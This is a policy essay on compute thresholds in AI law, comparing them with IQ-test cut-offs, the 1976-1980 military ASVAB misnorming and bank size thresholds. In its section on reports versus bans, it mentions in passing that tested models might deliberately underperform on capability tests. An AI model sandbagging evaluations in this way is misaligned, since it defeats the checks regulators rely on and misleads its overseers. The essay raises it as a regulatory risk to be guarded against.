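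A second change affects agencies that turn a statute's words into numerical thresholds. For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress passed a law covering "the most capable models" and an agency interpreted the phrase as a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, a developer could argue that the phrase refers to what models can do, and a judge would owe the agency's reading no deference.

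Congress can still avoid the problem by expressly authorising an agency to set a threshold. Courts would then check that the agency had stayed within its authority and reasoned properly, rather than choose the number themselves. This is a reason to word the authorisation carefully in the federal bills now under discussion, all of which would leave difficult technical decisions to a regulator.

### Compelled speech

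Most duties under the state AI laws involve publishing or reporting something, so they can be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, is already making this argument against another California law, AB 2013. That law, which has no compute threshold, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data.

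xAI sued in December 2025. It argues that the law forces it to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. According to the ruling, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes at length, AB 2013 probably compels only commercial speech, since it gives the public information for choosing among AI products. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It made its case on 18 November, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

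Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the case matters to laws with compute thresholds. The appeal judges have to choose how strictly to test the law:

- Under *strict scrutiny*, which xAI wants, the state must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Few laws survive this.
- Under *intermediate scrutiny*, which the trial judge applied, the state needs a substantial interest and a reasonably close fit between that interest and the law.
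- Under the lenient test that California prefers, a requirement to disclose plain facts about a product needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim.

A broad win for xAI could endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, expects California to win. He isn't neutral, but the March ruling supports his prediction.

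SB 53 may nevertheless be more vulnerable than AB 2013. A list of data sources is a matter of fact, while SB 53 makes large developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk, which involve opinion and prediction. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because the reports would express views on contested subjects. The court made a similar distinction in its November 2026 decision on climate reporting. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If judges treated AI the same way, a state could probably make a company disclose its training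 compute more easily than its views on how dangerous the model is.

### State power and federal pre-emption

The Constitution also limits how far one state may regulate business elsewhere. Under the *Dormant Commerce Clause*, a doctrine that judges infer from Congress's power over interstate trade, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state companies or burden interstate commerce excessively. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* considers New York's law safer from this challenge than California's SB 53, because only New York's is limited to models developed or operated at least partly in the state. But the Supreme Court made these claims harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so it would probably survive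 too.

*Pre-emption* is a larger threat. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. A presidential order generally can't do this alone. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made some federal funding depend on whether states enforce those laws. States have not been much deterred. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported six months later that several were regulating more. Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier AI law on 6 July (*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, WGLT, 2026).

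Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Such a law would remove California's threshold without any court deciding whether 10²⁶ was a sensible number.

### The lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no lawsuit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. None of the known AI cases challenges a compute threshold. xAI's second suit, filed in Colorado in April, challenges a law on discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions about people. That law defines its scope by how people use a system, and it too has no operation count. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) lists the suit's grounds as free speech,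 interstate commerce, due process and equal protection.

Developers have little reason to sue over the 10²⁶ threshold. The duties are light, and a company with a model just above the threshold can comply for much less than a constitutional case would cost. Winning might not help for long, because the legislature could replace a threshold rejected as a bad measure of danger with something stricter. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called its threshold "an acceptable starting point". RAISE is not yet in force.

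People who think the threshold is too high have even fewer options, because federal courts generally don't let someone sue the government for failing to regulate somebody else. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits instead sued five AI companies directly in November 2026, asking for a freeze on frontier development. Winning that case would not change the 10²⁶ threshold.

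### Is a fixed compute line irrational?

A developer that did want to attack the number could argue that it violates equal protection, which requires even ordinary economic laws to have a rational basis. The argument might run as follows:

1. A law that treats two developers differently must have a rational connection to its purpose, and the main purpose of SB 53 is to reduce catastrophic risk.
2. That risk depends on what a model can do and who can use it, and training compute is only a crude proxy for capability.
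3. The threshold therefore covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. By December 2026 it had missed several models that advanced the frontier.
4. Better algorithms make the mismatch worse every year.
5. The number may also cause harm. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that a developer might stop training just below the threshold, leaving a model more error-prone than it would otherwise have been.
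6. Legislators could have used capability evaluations, and they recorded no reason for choosing 10²⁶.
7. So the threshold is not rationally connected to the law's purpose.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, although most of them are true or at least plausible and together they make a good case for amending the law. American courts require very little of an economic law. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that such a law stands if a judge can imagine any reasonable justification for it. The legislature does not have to state its reasons or produce evidence, which defeats the sixth premise.

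A 1976 Supreme Court case about police officers answers the second and third grounds. Massachusetts made state troopers retire at 50 to keep the force fit. Robert Murgia had passed a demanding medical examination a few months before his fiftieth birthday, and the state already examined officers individually, so it had a better measure of fitness than age. The Court upheld the rule anyway, because fitness tends to decline with age and the Court required no closer relationship than that. Compute is related to capability in the same loose way, and a state without reliable tests of its own has more reason to rely on a proxy than Massachusetts had.

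The developer's argument also leaves out that a compute threshold is predictable, which protects SB 53 from a vagueness claim. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who doubt that compute is the right measure, want a clear criterion, because they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty.

The law could become easier to challenge on the fourth premise over time. In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Court said that a law based on particular facts may be challenged when those facts no longer exist. If nearly all the most capable models came from training runs below 10²⁶ operations, and the runs above it produced nothing unusual, a judge might struggle to imagine a justification for the law. The evidence is far from showing this, because larger runs still tend to produce more capable models, other things being equal.

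The quality of the number would matter much sooner if the Ninth Circuit adopted a strict test in the xAI case. California would have to show that its disclosure duties closely fit their purpose, and a developer could use Anthropic's figures to show how many frontier models those duties miss.

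## Upkeep: who maintains a measure once law depends on it

A court that strikes down a threshold seldom chooses the replacement, and a court that upholds one rarely returns years later to see whether it is still accurate. Somebody else has to do that work. *Upkeep* means checking, re-norming, revising and retiring a measure for as long as law depends on it. For intelligence tests, several groups share the duties:

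| Duty | Who performs it for intelligence tests |
|---|---|
| State the construct | The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities defines intellectual disability; publishers say what each test measures |
| Publish the error | Publishers, in test manuals |
| Re-norm on a schedule | Publishers, on dates they choose |
| Protect test content | Publishers and psychologists, sometimes with help from courts |
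| Qualify the people who give the test | State licensing boards; publishers also restrict who may buy it |
| Hear disputes | Courts and special-education hearing officers |
| Retire the measure | Publishers withdraw old editions; only a legislature or court can end a legal use |

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American associations of psychologists, education researchers and measurement specialists, is the nearest thing to a common rulebook. Under the 2014 edition, a publisher that supplies norms should update them often enough to keep scores accurate for as long as it sells the test. Anyone who uses a test for a new purpose is responsible for validating that use. But the associations can't fine a publisher or withdraw a test. Their rules matter in law only when a judge or agency relies on them. The federal employment guidelines applied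 in *Albemarle*, for example, drew on an earlier edition.

Publishers also have commercial reasons both to delay a new edition and to hurry it. A new edition requires an expensive national norm sample, but it also lets the publisher sell new kits to every clinic. The Wechsler test for adults came out in 1955, and new editions followed after 26, 16, 11 and 16 years. These commercial reasons don't depend on whether a defendant's score is accurate, and no publisher gains much by advertising that its current edition gives inflated scores.

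Publishers keep test questions secret because a question loses its value once examinees have seen it, and because the questions are what they sell. The US Supreme Court protected this secrecy in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), when it refused to make a power company give its aptitude tests to a union. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a test. Judge Grady's Chicago ruling showed this conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny in 1980, when he printed the Wechsler questions and answers in it.

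The definition of intellectual disability can change while the statutes that depend on it stay the same. In 2021 the professional association raised the age by which the disability must begin from 18 to 22, but Arizona's death-penalty law still uses 18. Courts partly correct this mismatch. In *Moore*, the Supreme Court held that states need not follow every detail of the latest medical guide but may not disregard current medical standards.

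Nobody is responsible for the whole list. That need not be a problem if each group does its part, and putting one body in charge does not guarantee a sound measure. The US military once owned its test, wrote the norms, trained the examiners and set the standards, and still used a badly wrong scale for almost five years.

### The military misnorming

Congress first wrote a passing score for military service into law in 1948, at the 13th percentile. In 1951 it lowered the score to the 10th percentile to make more men available for the draft, according to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). The percentiles were based on the men serving on 31 December 1944, so a recruit's score depended on a table that converted his number of correct answers into a percentile of that group.

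In May 1974 the Pentagon decided that all the services should use a single test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), and wanted it ready by September 1975. *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), 1974-1980* (Fischl, Hoshaw and colleagues, 1980) is the fullest account of what followed. Current and former members of the group that had developed the test wrote it in eight days after the error became public. They had some reason to present the group favorably, but they included plenty that embarrassed them.

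The Navy wanted nine more months to find out whether the new test predicted success in its training schools. The assistant secretary in charge allowed one month, writing "OK, but I don't like the delay". After the test had gone to the printers, the Army asked for easier questions, which delayed the start until 1 January 1976.

Researchers had only October 1975 to test the norm sample and a few weeks to analyse the results. They used a method called *equating*, in which the same people take a new test and an old one. If the lowest 20% score 30 or below on the new test and 25 or below on the old one, a 30 on the new test gets the same percentile as a 25 on the old one. For earlier tests, researchers had given recruits a wartime test as the reference, which tied the new scores directly to the 1944 population. This time they used the services' more recent tests as the reference. They tested about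 1,500 people on each form of the ASVAB. To have equal numbers in each tenth of the score range, they kept only 530 for one of the two enlistment forms and 460 for the other.

The small samples can't explain what went wrong. With 460 people, chance would typically move a percentile by about two points, whereas the error near the bottom of the scale was about 15. Something must have pushed the scores in one direction, and there are two plausible candidates:

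- Low-scoring applicants took as their reference test one that the Army was already using to screen them. Anyone whom a recruiter had coached would have scored too high on it.
- Army researchers suspected that some examiners had allowed too little time for parts of the new test, which would have made scores on it too low.

Either flaw would have matched a low raw score on the new test with too high a percentile.

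### How long the correction took

The senior committee that supervised the test stopped meeting in August 1975, because officials thought only technical work remained, and did not meet again for three years. By April 1976 the technical group could see that too many recruits were scoring in the top categories. *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*, from CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy and Marine Corps, describes how a Marine general approached CNA analyst Bill Sims. The recruits were the brightest ever according to the test, but drill instructors found them "just slow, really slow".

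In July 1976 a CNA study of 3,300 recruits concluded that scores were too high across the whole range. The other services accepted this only for the upper half of it, pointing out that the proportion of recruits in the low categories had not risen.

That was poor evidence, because they were using the faulty scale to put recruits into those categories. Category IV covered the 10th to 30th percentiles, and the law barred anyone in Category V, below the 10th. An inflated scale moved some people from Category IV into Category III and others from Category V into Category IV. The recorded size of Category IV could therefore stay the same while the average ability of the people in it fell.

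The services agreed on a new table that mainly corrected the top of the scale. Sims later described it as "a negotiated position between divergent analyses". One memo from the negotiations lists scores that "would probably be acceptable to Army policy maker", but the group did not adopt them, and an Army official denied that the supply of recruits had influenced the decision. Congress suspected that the error was deliberate, but the National Research Council found that suspicion apparently unfounded. Still, a stricter scale would have made recruiting harder in the first years after the draft ended, so the services had little reason to look for an error in the lower half.

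Two services then tightened their own screening to protect themselves, the Marine Corps in November 1976 by raising its requirement on a supplementary score, and the Navy the following April. Neither change corrected the common scale, and the Navy kept reporting its recruits to the Pentagon in the old categories. Momentum for a full re-norming faded in January 1978, when a replacement test was nearly ready and an Army analysis had suggested that stricter norms would barely change how many applicants qualified.

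Sims ran a better study in 1979, in which Marine recruits took both the current test and one that the services had used in the 1960s. He concluded that the Pentagon's reports on the ability of its recruits were probably "seriously in error". The technical group saw no obvious flaw in his work, but because the correction was so large, the group asked for two more studies, one of applicants and one of high-school students. The Pentagon told Congress about the problem in February 1980. According to *The "Misnorming" of the U.S. Military's Entrance Examination* (Angrist, 1993), it adopted a correct scale that October, four and a half years after the first signs of the problem.

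### The recruits who should have failed

The National Research Council estimates that the error let in about 250,000 recruits, while CNA estimates about 360,000. Angrist cites an estimate that 25.6% of the men who enlisted between 1976 and 1980, and 41% of the Black men, would not have met the usual standards. The services were taking in roughly 300,000 people a year, so the 25.6% figure fits CNA's estimate better. Most of these recruits fell short only of the services' own standards, but some belonged in Category V, below the minimum set by Congress.

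When Congress asked how these recruits were performing, the Pentagon had no good answer. The National Research Council described the link between test scores and satisfactory work as "more assumed than empirically established". The Pentagon therefore began a project in which examiners scored more than 15,000 troops in about 30 jobs as they carried out actual tasks. A decade later, the results showed that the ASVAB was a reasonably valid predictor of how well people could do entry-level jobs.

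The misnormed recruits therefore probably did worse on average than those who would have qualified anyway, but they weren't necessarily incompetent. The project ranked people against others in the same job, and the National Research Council's committee objected that this could not show whether anyone was good enough. The committee wanted criterion-referenced tests, which measure mastery against a fixed standard. The best guide to how the misnormed recruits did is probably Project 100,000, whose men had similarly low scores and mostly served satisfactorily.

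Correcting the scale also hurt some applicants. Angrist followed male applicants before and after the change and estimated that enlistments fell by 575 for every 1,000 nonwhite men it disqualified and by 477 for every 1,000 white men. Qualified nonwhite applicants were more likely to enlist than qualified white applicants, so raising the standard led to a larger drop in enlistment among nonwhite men.

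### What Congress and the Pentagon changed

In September 1980 Congress limited the share of recruits who scored in the 10th to 30th percentiles. The cap was 25% of all recruits for two years, then 20% of each service's recruits, according to the legislative history in the United States Code's *Limitation on enlistment and induction of persons* (2024). In 1981 Congress also required applicants who had not finished high school to score at or above the 31st percentile.

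Until October 1984, the Pentagon compared recruits' test scores with those of men from 1944. It then switched to norms from a nationally representative sample of people aged 18 to 23 whom it had tested. According to the National Research Council, the Pentagon also asked the National Academy of Sciences to review its job-performance research, partly to restore the credibility of its tests.

*Evaluating the Appropriateness of the Numerical Operations and Math Knowledge Subtests* (Maier and Hiatt, 1986) reports that an arithmetic subtest added to the enlistment score in 1980 had already required two further adjustments to the scale.

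A dispute over who counts the low scorers has since returned. In December 2023 Congress cut the cap on low-scoring recruits to 4%. The Secretary of Defense may raise it to 20% for a service that asks, but must then notify Congress within 30 days. When Congress cut the cap, the Army and Navy were already sending low scorers to preparatory courses. In May 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the Army had let trainees retake the test after as little as seven days, though its own policy required six months. The Army then used the new scores to move recruits out of Category IV and so avoided the extra oversight.

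A second investigation found that both services had counted scores from after the courses, according to Military Times' *Army, Navy underreported low-scoring recruits, DOD watchdog finds* (2025). 19FortyFive reports that the Pentagon defended using the later scores because a main purpose of the courses was to raise recruits' academic skills. That argument is reasonable for a recruit who has spent months learning mathematics, but much weaker for one who retakes the test after a week, when practice alone can raise a score.

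### The same duties for AI thresholds

AI thresholds are younger, and some of the duties have no owner yet:

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| State the construct | The EU defines high-impact capabilities; California defines catastrophic risk but ties coverage to compute |
| Publish the error | The European Commission accepts a 30% error in compute estimates; state laws require no error range for capability scores |
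| Re-norm on a schedule | The Commission has the power but no fixed date; California has a yearly review but no power to act on it |
| Protect test content | Developers and government institutes keep many tests private by choice |
| Qualify the testers | No licensing system is in force; federal bills would create one |
| Hear disputes | The Commission and the EU's General Court; ordinary courts in the United States |
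| Retire the measure | Legislatures |

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does so by *delegated act*, a rule the Commission writes itself after consulting national experts. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. This process is much faster than amending the Act.

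A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, also advises the Commission on classifying models and on methods for evaluating them. The Commission's Joint Research Centre provides technical studies, but the Commission has not followed the advice of Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change the training-compute threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators. Dropping training compute as a measure would probably require Parliament and the member state governments to amend the Act. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to let policymakers replace a metric as well as update its value.

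California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders could verify the result. A compute count meets these criteria better than almost any capability test. The department must also follow a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes.

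The department can recommend changes to the threshold but can't make them. If legislators accepted its first recommendations during 2027, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, better algorithms might have cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds.

New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports, starting in 2027. The threshold of 10²⁶ remains in the statute. The federal FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would assign one of the missing duties by licensing private verifiers, while the SAFE AI Act would rely more on government staff. Government institutes already test models in Britain and the United States, but mostly under voluntary agreements, and they don't set any legal threshold. The EU's AI Office has more authority because it can demand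 access to a model and evaluate it.

No legislature or agency appears to have revised a compute threshold for frontier models after it took effect. The Commission's lower figure and New York's cost condition both changed before the rules applied. The 2023 federal threshold lapsed with the order that contained it, so nobody had to decide whether the number was still right.

### Statute or delegation

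When a statute specifies the number, developers know their duties before they start a long training run. The number is also harder to change quietly than one set by an agency, because legislators have to vote in public. An agency may depend on the companies it regulates for information, and its staff may depend on them for future jobs. The norms that the services negotiated in 1976 show how a technical body can settle a factual question by bargaining without outsiders knowing.

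Justice Alito raised a democratic objection in his *Hall* dissent, arguing that the Court was replacing society's standards with those of professional associations, whose views change and who are not accountable to voters. The same objection applies to any expert panel that decides which AI models are dangerous enough to regulate.

But a fixed number offers limited protection, because whoever maintains the scale can change the real standard without amending the statute. The 10th percentile that Congress had written into law stayed in place throughout the misnorming, while people who belonged below it passed because the conversion table was wrong. For a compute threshold, the rules on what to count serve the same function as the conversion table. If a regulator stopped counting the compute used to generate synthetic training text, some models would fall below the unchanged threshold of 10²⁵.

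Legislatures can also change a threshold for convenience. In 1951 Congress lowered the passing score because it needed more men. The services set their own higher requirements in a similar way. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Predicting Readiness for Military Service* describes the scores needed for particular military jobs as a compromise between what the services would like and the recruits they can get.

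Delegating revisions offers speed and expertise. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want an expert panel to revise compute limits regularly. They have a particular reason to want limits that keep working, because they favour a system that could halt large training runs worldwide. They suggest that the panel adjust the limit whenever a new model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, which would give the panel evidence to act on. But this rule suits only a law aimed at a fixed level of capability, so a legislature that delegates the number still has to state the construct it stands for.

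The EU's record also shows that the power to act quickly doesn't ensure action. The Commission has no deadline for deciding whether the 10²⁵ threshold is still right, so it can put off the decision indefinitely. A better arrangement would combine the Commission's power with a yearly deadline like California's, and require published reasons even when the threshold stays the same.

The current cap on low-scoring recruits suggests how a legislature could keep some control. Congress set a normal cap and a maximum, and let an official raise the cap up to that maximum if he reports the change. An AI law could let an agency move a threshold within a range, with notice to the legislature, and apply each change only to training runs that begin at least six months after it. Developers would have a firm rule for any run they had already started. This would be slower than unlimited delegation. The legislature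 would also still need to review the range, because a sudden advance in algorithms could make all of it obsolete.

### Laboratories that score themselves

Revising a threshold does little good if nobody checks the numbers that companies compare with it. Developers count their own training operations, and OpenAI and Anthropic measured their published losses on private data. Both companies were publishing research and had no legal limit to stay under. If a law imposed one, they could choose which score counts, as the Army can with its preparatory courses.

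Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication alone can solve this, because outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend that the leading companies soon move to the next level, where auditors would see more private information and take less on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this for frontier AI.

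Auditors need checking as well, particularly if the companies they audit pay them. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The new body would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Government institutes aren't paid by the companies they test, but as long as testing is voluntary, they can only test what developers agree to share.

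The military case suggests that an auditor needs more than independence. CNA was hardly an outsider, since it worked for the Navy and Marine Corps, but its analysts identified the error within seven months of the test's introduction. They had the data and a client who suffered from the mistake, because Marine instructors had to train the recruits, but they lacked the authority to make the other services change the scale. An AI auditor would need both the data and that authority. It would also have to find errors without help from most of the people at risk from a wrongly scored model, because, unlike the Marine instructors with their recruits, they can't see how the model behaves until the company has released it.

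## How far the comparison between intelligence tests and AI thresholds holds

The history of intelligence testing is a guide to AI law only if the two cases are alike in the respects that caused the trouble. Written out in full, the argument from history is:

1. Intelligence tests harmed people once officials made scores the trigger for decisions.
2. The harm came from identifiable features of that use. Officials relied on scores without evidence for the purpose, treated cut-offs as verdicts, ignored error, let norms go stale and left nobody responsible for corrections.
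3. AI thresholds have the same features.
4. So AI thresholds need the same safeguards: validation for each use, an allowance for error, other evidence in doubtful cases, scheduled revision, independent scoring and a right of appeal.

### Testing the premises

Scores caused some of the harm, but some of it would have happened without them. To tell the difference, we can ask what officials would have done without a score. Florida's courts would have had to look at Freddie Lee Hall's school records if his score of 71 had not decided the case, so the score did harm him. Carrie Buck's score made much less difference, and in the Florida district that tested every second-grader, scores did some good. Critics of a compute threshold should ask the same question. Without the number, legislators would probably have written a vague phrase about "the most capable models" or passed no law at all.

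The claim about features treats two kinds of failure as one. Virginia's sterilisation law would have been just as cruel with a flawless Stanford-Binet, because the wrong lay in what the state did to people who scored low. In the death-penalty cases, the rule was meant to protect people with intellectual disability, and careless treatment of measurement error defeated that purpose. Better measurement helps only with the second kind of failure. That kind is also more likely for AI thresholds, because few people object to preventing catastrophes, though many doubt that the duties are worth the burden.

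The comparison also has a selection problem. Intelligence testing's worst episodes are well known because they went badly, so finding the same features in all of them doesn't show that those features caused the harm. The military misnorming had most of the features on the list, yet most of the recruits it let in probably served adequately. Florida relied on better tests, but the consequence was far worse, because the state nearly executed a man whom the Constitution may have protected.

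AI thresholds share several of the listed features. Compute is weak evidence of danger, the figure of 10²⁶ passed from one law to the next with little explanation, and nobody is responsible for several maintenance duties. But people have been less overconfident about AI thresholds than they were about intelligence tests. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that researchers clearly disagree about compute thresholds. Some favour them if regulators design them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. This openness is healthy, but Binet was also open about his test's limits, and that did little to prevent its misuse.

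### Where a model differs from a person

Even if all three premises were true, AI thresholds wouldn't necessarily need the same safeguards as intelligence tests, because many of those safeguards exist to protect the person taking the test.

Hall faced execution and had a constitutional claim. The AI laws give a model no rights of its own, and its developer is usually a company with lawyers. These differences weaken the case for giving the scored party the benefit of the doubt. The common objection that any cut-off denies people the individual consideration they deserve also doesn't apply, because nobody owes that consideration to a training run.

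Classification errors harm different people in the two settings. A court that wrongly classifies a defendant as not intellectually disabled exposes him to execution. If an AI threshold misses a dangerous model, the victims are members of the public who had no part in the classification, while a false alarm gives the developer some unnecessary compliance work. An error range like the one in *Hall* should therefore favour the public by keeping borderline models covered. Brundage and colleagues point out that people will disagree about how many false alarms to accept in exchange for fewer misses.

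False alarms become a serious problem if legislators lower the threshold every time a threat falls below it. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful campaigns with the compute that ordinary businesses and universities use. A single academic experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A limit low enough to stop harmful campaigns would therefore disrupt a great deal of harmless work.

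Compute is easier to measure than intelligence, because operations can be counted but intelligence has to be inferred. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because developers do the counting themselves, whereas a psychologist who tests a defendant sees him answer the questions. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and have no independent technical means of checking them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing is breaking the law or exempt from it.

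Norms are harder to set and keep current for AI than for people. A test publisher can sample thousands of people of the same age, and the population changes slowly. At Flynn's rate of 0.3 points a year, norms take 50 years to drift by one standard deviation, while the middle estimate is that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold in about two years. AI also lacks a stable population of models to sample, because a few companies make most of the important ones and build many of them from one another. These problems favour tests with a fixed standard, such as whether a model can complete a particular attack, over thresholds defined by rank. They also make frequent revision more important than it has been for IQ tests.

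Finally, an AI developer controls the model, the training data and often the test. A defendant can feign a low IQ score, but he can't redesign his own mind to score just below the cut-off. Because developers know a fixed threshold in advance and can plan around it, it is fairer to them than an IQ cut-off is to a child, but also much easier to evade. AI thresholds therefore need fewer safeguards for the party being tested than IQ cut-offs do, and more safeguards against evasion.

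### The same line as a report and as a ban

A law could require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to send the government a short report. Another law could use the same number and counting rules but make it a crime to train past that point.

Some invented figures show how differently the two laws treat uncertainty. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage on average. A report lets officials prevent 1% of that, or $100 million, and costs $1 million to prepare. It is worth requiring if the chance that a model is dangerous is above 1%:

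$1 million / $100 million = 1%

A ban prevents all the damage but gives up, say, $2 billion of benefits from each model, so it is worth imposing only above 20%:

$2 billion / $10 billion = 20%

If 5% of the models above the line are dangerous, the report is a good rule and the ban is a bad one, although the instrument and the cut-off are identical. The two laws also need different safeguards:

| Safeguard | If crossing the line requires a report | If crossing the line is a crime |
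|---|---|---|
| Validity | A rough link between compute and capability | Evidence that models above the line are dangerous enough to justify losing their benefits |
| Error | A company close to the line can simply report | A margin below the line, and a running count during training |
| Other evidence | Hardly needed | A way to show in advance that a particular run is safe |
| Verification | Occasional audits | Independent monitoring of chips, because evasion is worth far more |
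| Revision | Yearly | Whenever better algorithms bring the same danger below the line |
| Appeal | Ordinary courts | A quick decision by someone other than the official who refused permission |

The consequences of an estimation error depend on the law. If a developer plans to use 8 × 10²⁵ operations but uses 30% more, it ends up at 1.04 × 10²⁶. It then files a late report under the first law, but has accidentally committed a crime under the second.

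If the law kept the ban but changed the test, forbidding the release of any model that scores above 70% on a set of hacking tasks, almost everything in the right-hand column would still apply. The law would still need strong evidence that the score indicates danger, independent testers and a fast appeal. But testers would now worry about models that deliberately underperform or that nobody has tested hard enough. Changing the instrument changes where the mistakes come from, but not how many the law can tolerate, which depends on the consequence. Similarly, a school that offers free tutoring to every child with an IQ score below 70 needs few of the safeguards that a court needs before it relies on the same number.

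AI proposals already attach different consequences to the same number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁵ operations. Two other proposals would require only licensing or monitoring at 10²⁵ and ban training at 10²⁷. The fourth would start regulating at 10²² and prohibit training at 10²⁴. Three of the four leave a hundredfold gap between closer supervision and prohibition, much as Arizona screens defendants at an IQ of 75 and defines disability at 70. The gap is sensible because it gives officials time to examine a developer before the harsher rule applies.

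*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that compute thresholds do not govern what happens to a model after training, and this would be true even of a ban on training. The gap is tolerable in a reporting rule, which is meant only as a first step, but it is a serious weakness in a rule that gives up large benefits for safety.

A threshold that triggers only light duties still carries the risk that lawmakers will later attach heavier ones to it. California's SB 1047 took its number from Biden's reporting order and attached much heavier duties to it. A reporting law should therefore state that its number was chosen for reporting and must be justified again before anyone attaches a heavier duty to it.

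### Closer comparisons: drivers and banks

Blood alcohol limits are an attractive but imperfect model for AI law. Blood alcohol is a proxy for dangerous driving that police can check in minutes, and researchers can compare the levels of drivers who crashed with those of drivers on the same roads who didn't. AI regulators have no such record of catastrophes. Police also run the breath tests themselves, whereas most AI developers test their own models.

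Bank regulation is a closer comparison to AI thresholds than intelligence testing is. It scores a company using figures from the company's own books, and the company's failure can hurt people who never dealt with it. It also uses a proxy, treating size as a sign of risk. Congressional Research Service's *The $50 Billion Threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act* explains that many economists blame systemic risk on banks that are too interconnected or too complex, and that an asset threshold is a cheap and transparent substitute if size tracks those qualities well. The Kansas City Fed warns that size may be a poor guide to risk, because smaller banks may be more likely to fail.

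#### Banks that stop just below the line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave US banks extra duties at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, counted the banks within 20% of each line and divided the number below by the number above:

| Asset level | 2003–2006 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (new duties) | 1.2 | 3.3 |
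| $25 billion (no new duties) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| $50 billion (new duties) | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The ratio at $25 billion did not change, so a general change in bank sizes is an unlikely explanation. Later events support this. In 2019 regulators removed the $50 billion threshold for large banks and created new ones, including at $100 billion and $250 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found that banks then clustered less below the old threshold and more below these two new ones, especially $100 billion. Some banks still grew past them, so the thresholds slowed growth but did not stop it.

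A modest cost was enough to produce this clustering. *Watch What They Do*, by Alvero, Ando and Xiao, uses it to estimate that the rules cost a bank with $50 billion in assets about $4.16 million a year, or roughly half a percent of its profits.

AI developers may have even more reason than banks to avoid crossing a threshold. A bank that refuses to grow gives up business, but if capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a developer that cuts a training run from 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁶ loses only about 2% of the capability that a tenfold increase in compute would add. Regulators would also find clustering near the threshold harder to detect among AI developers, because there are few frontier models and companies often keep their operation counts private.

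#### The cost of raising a line

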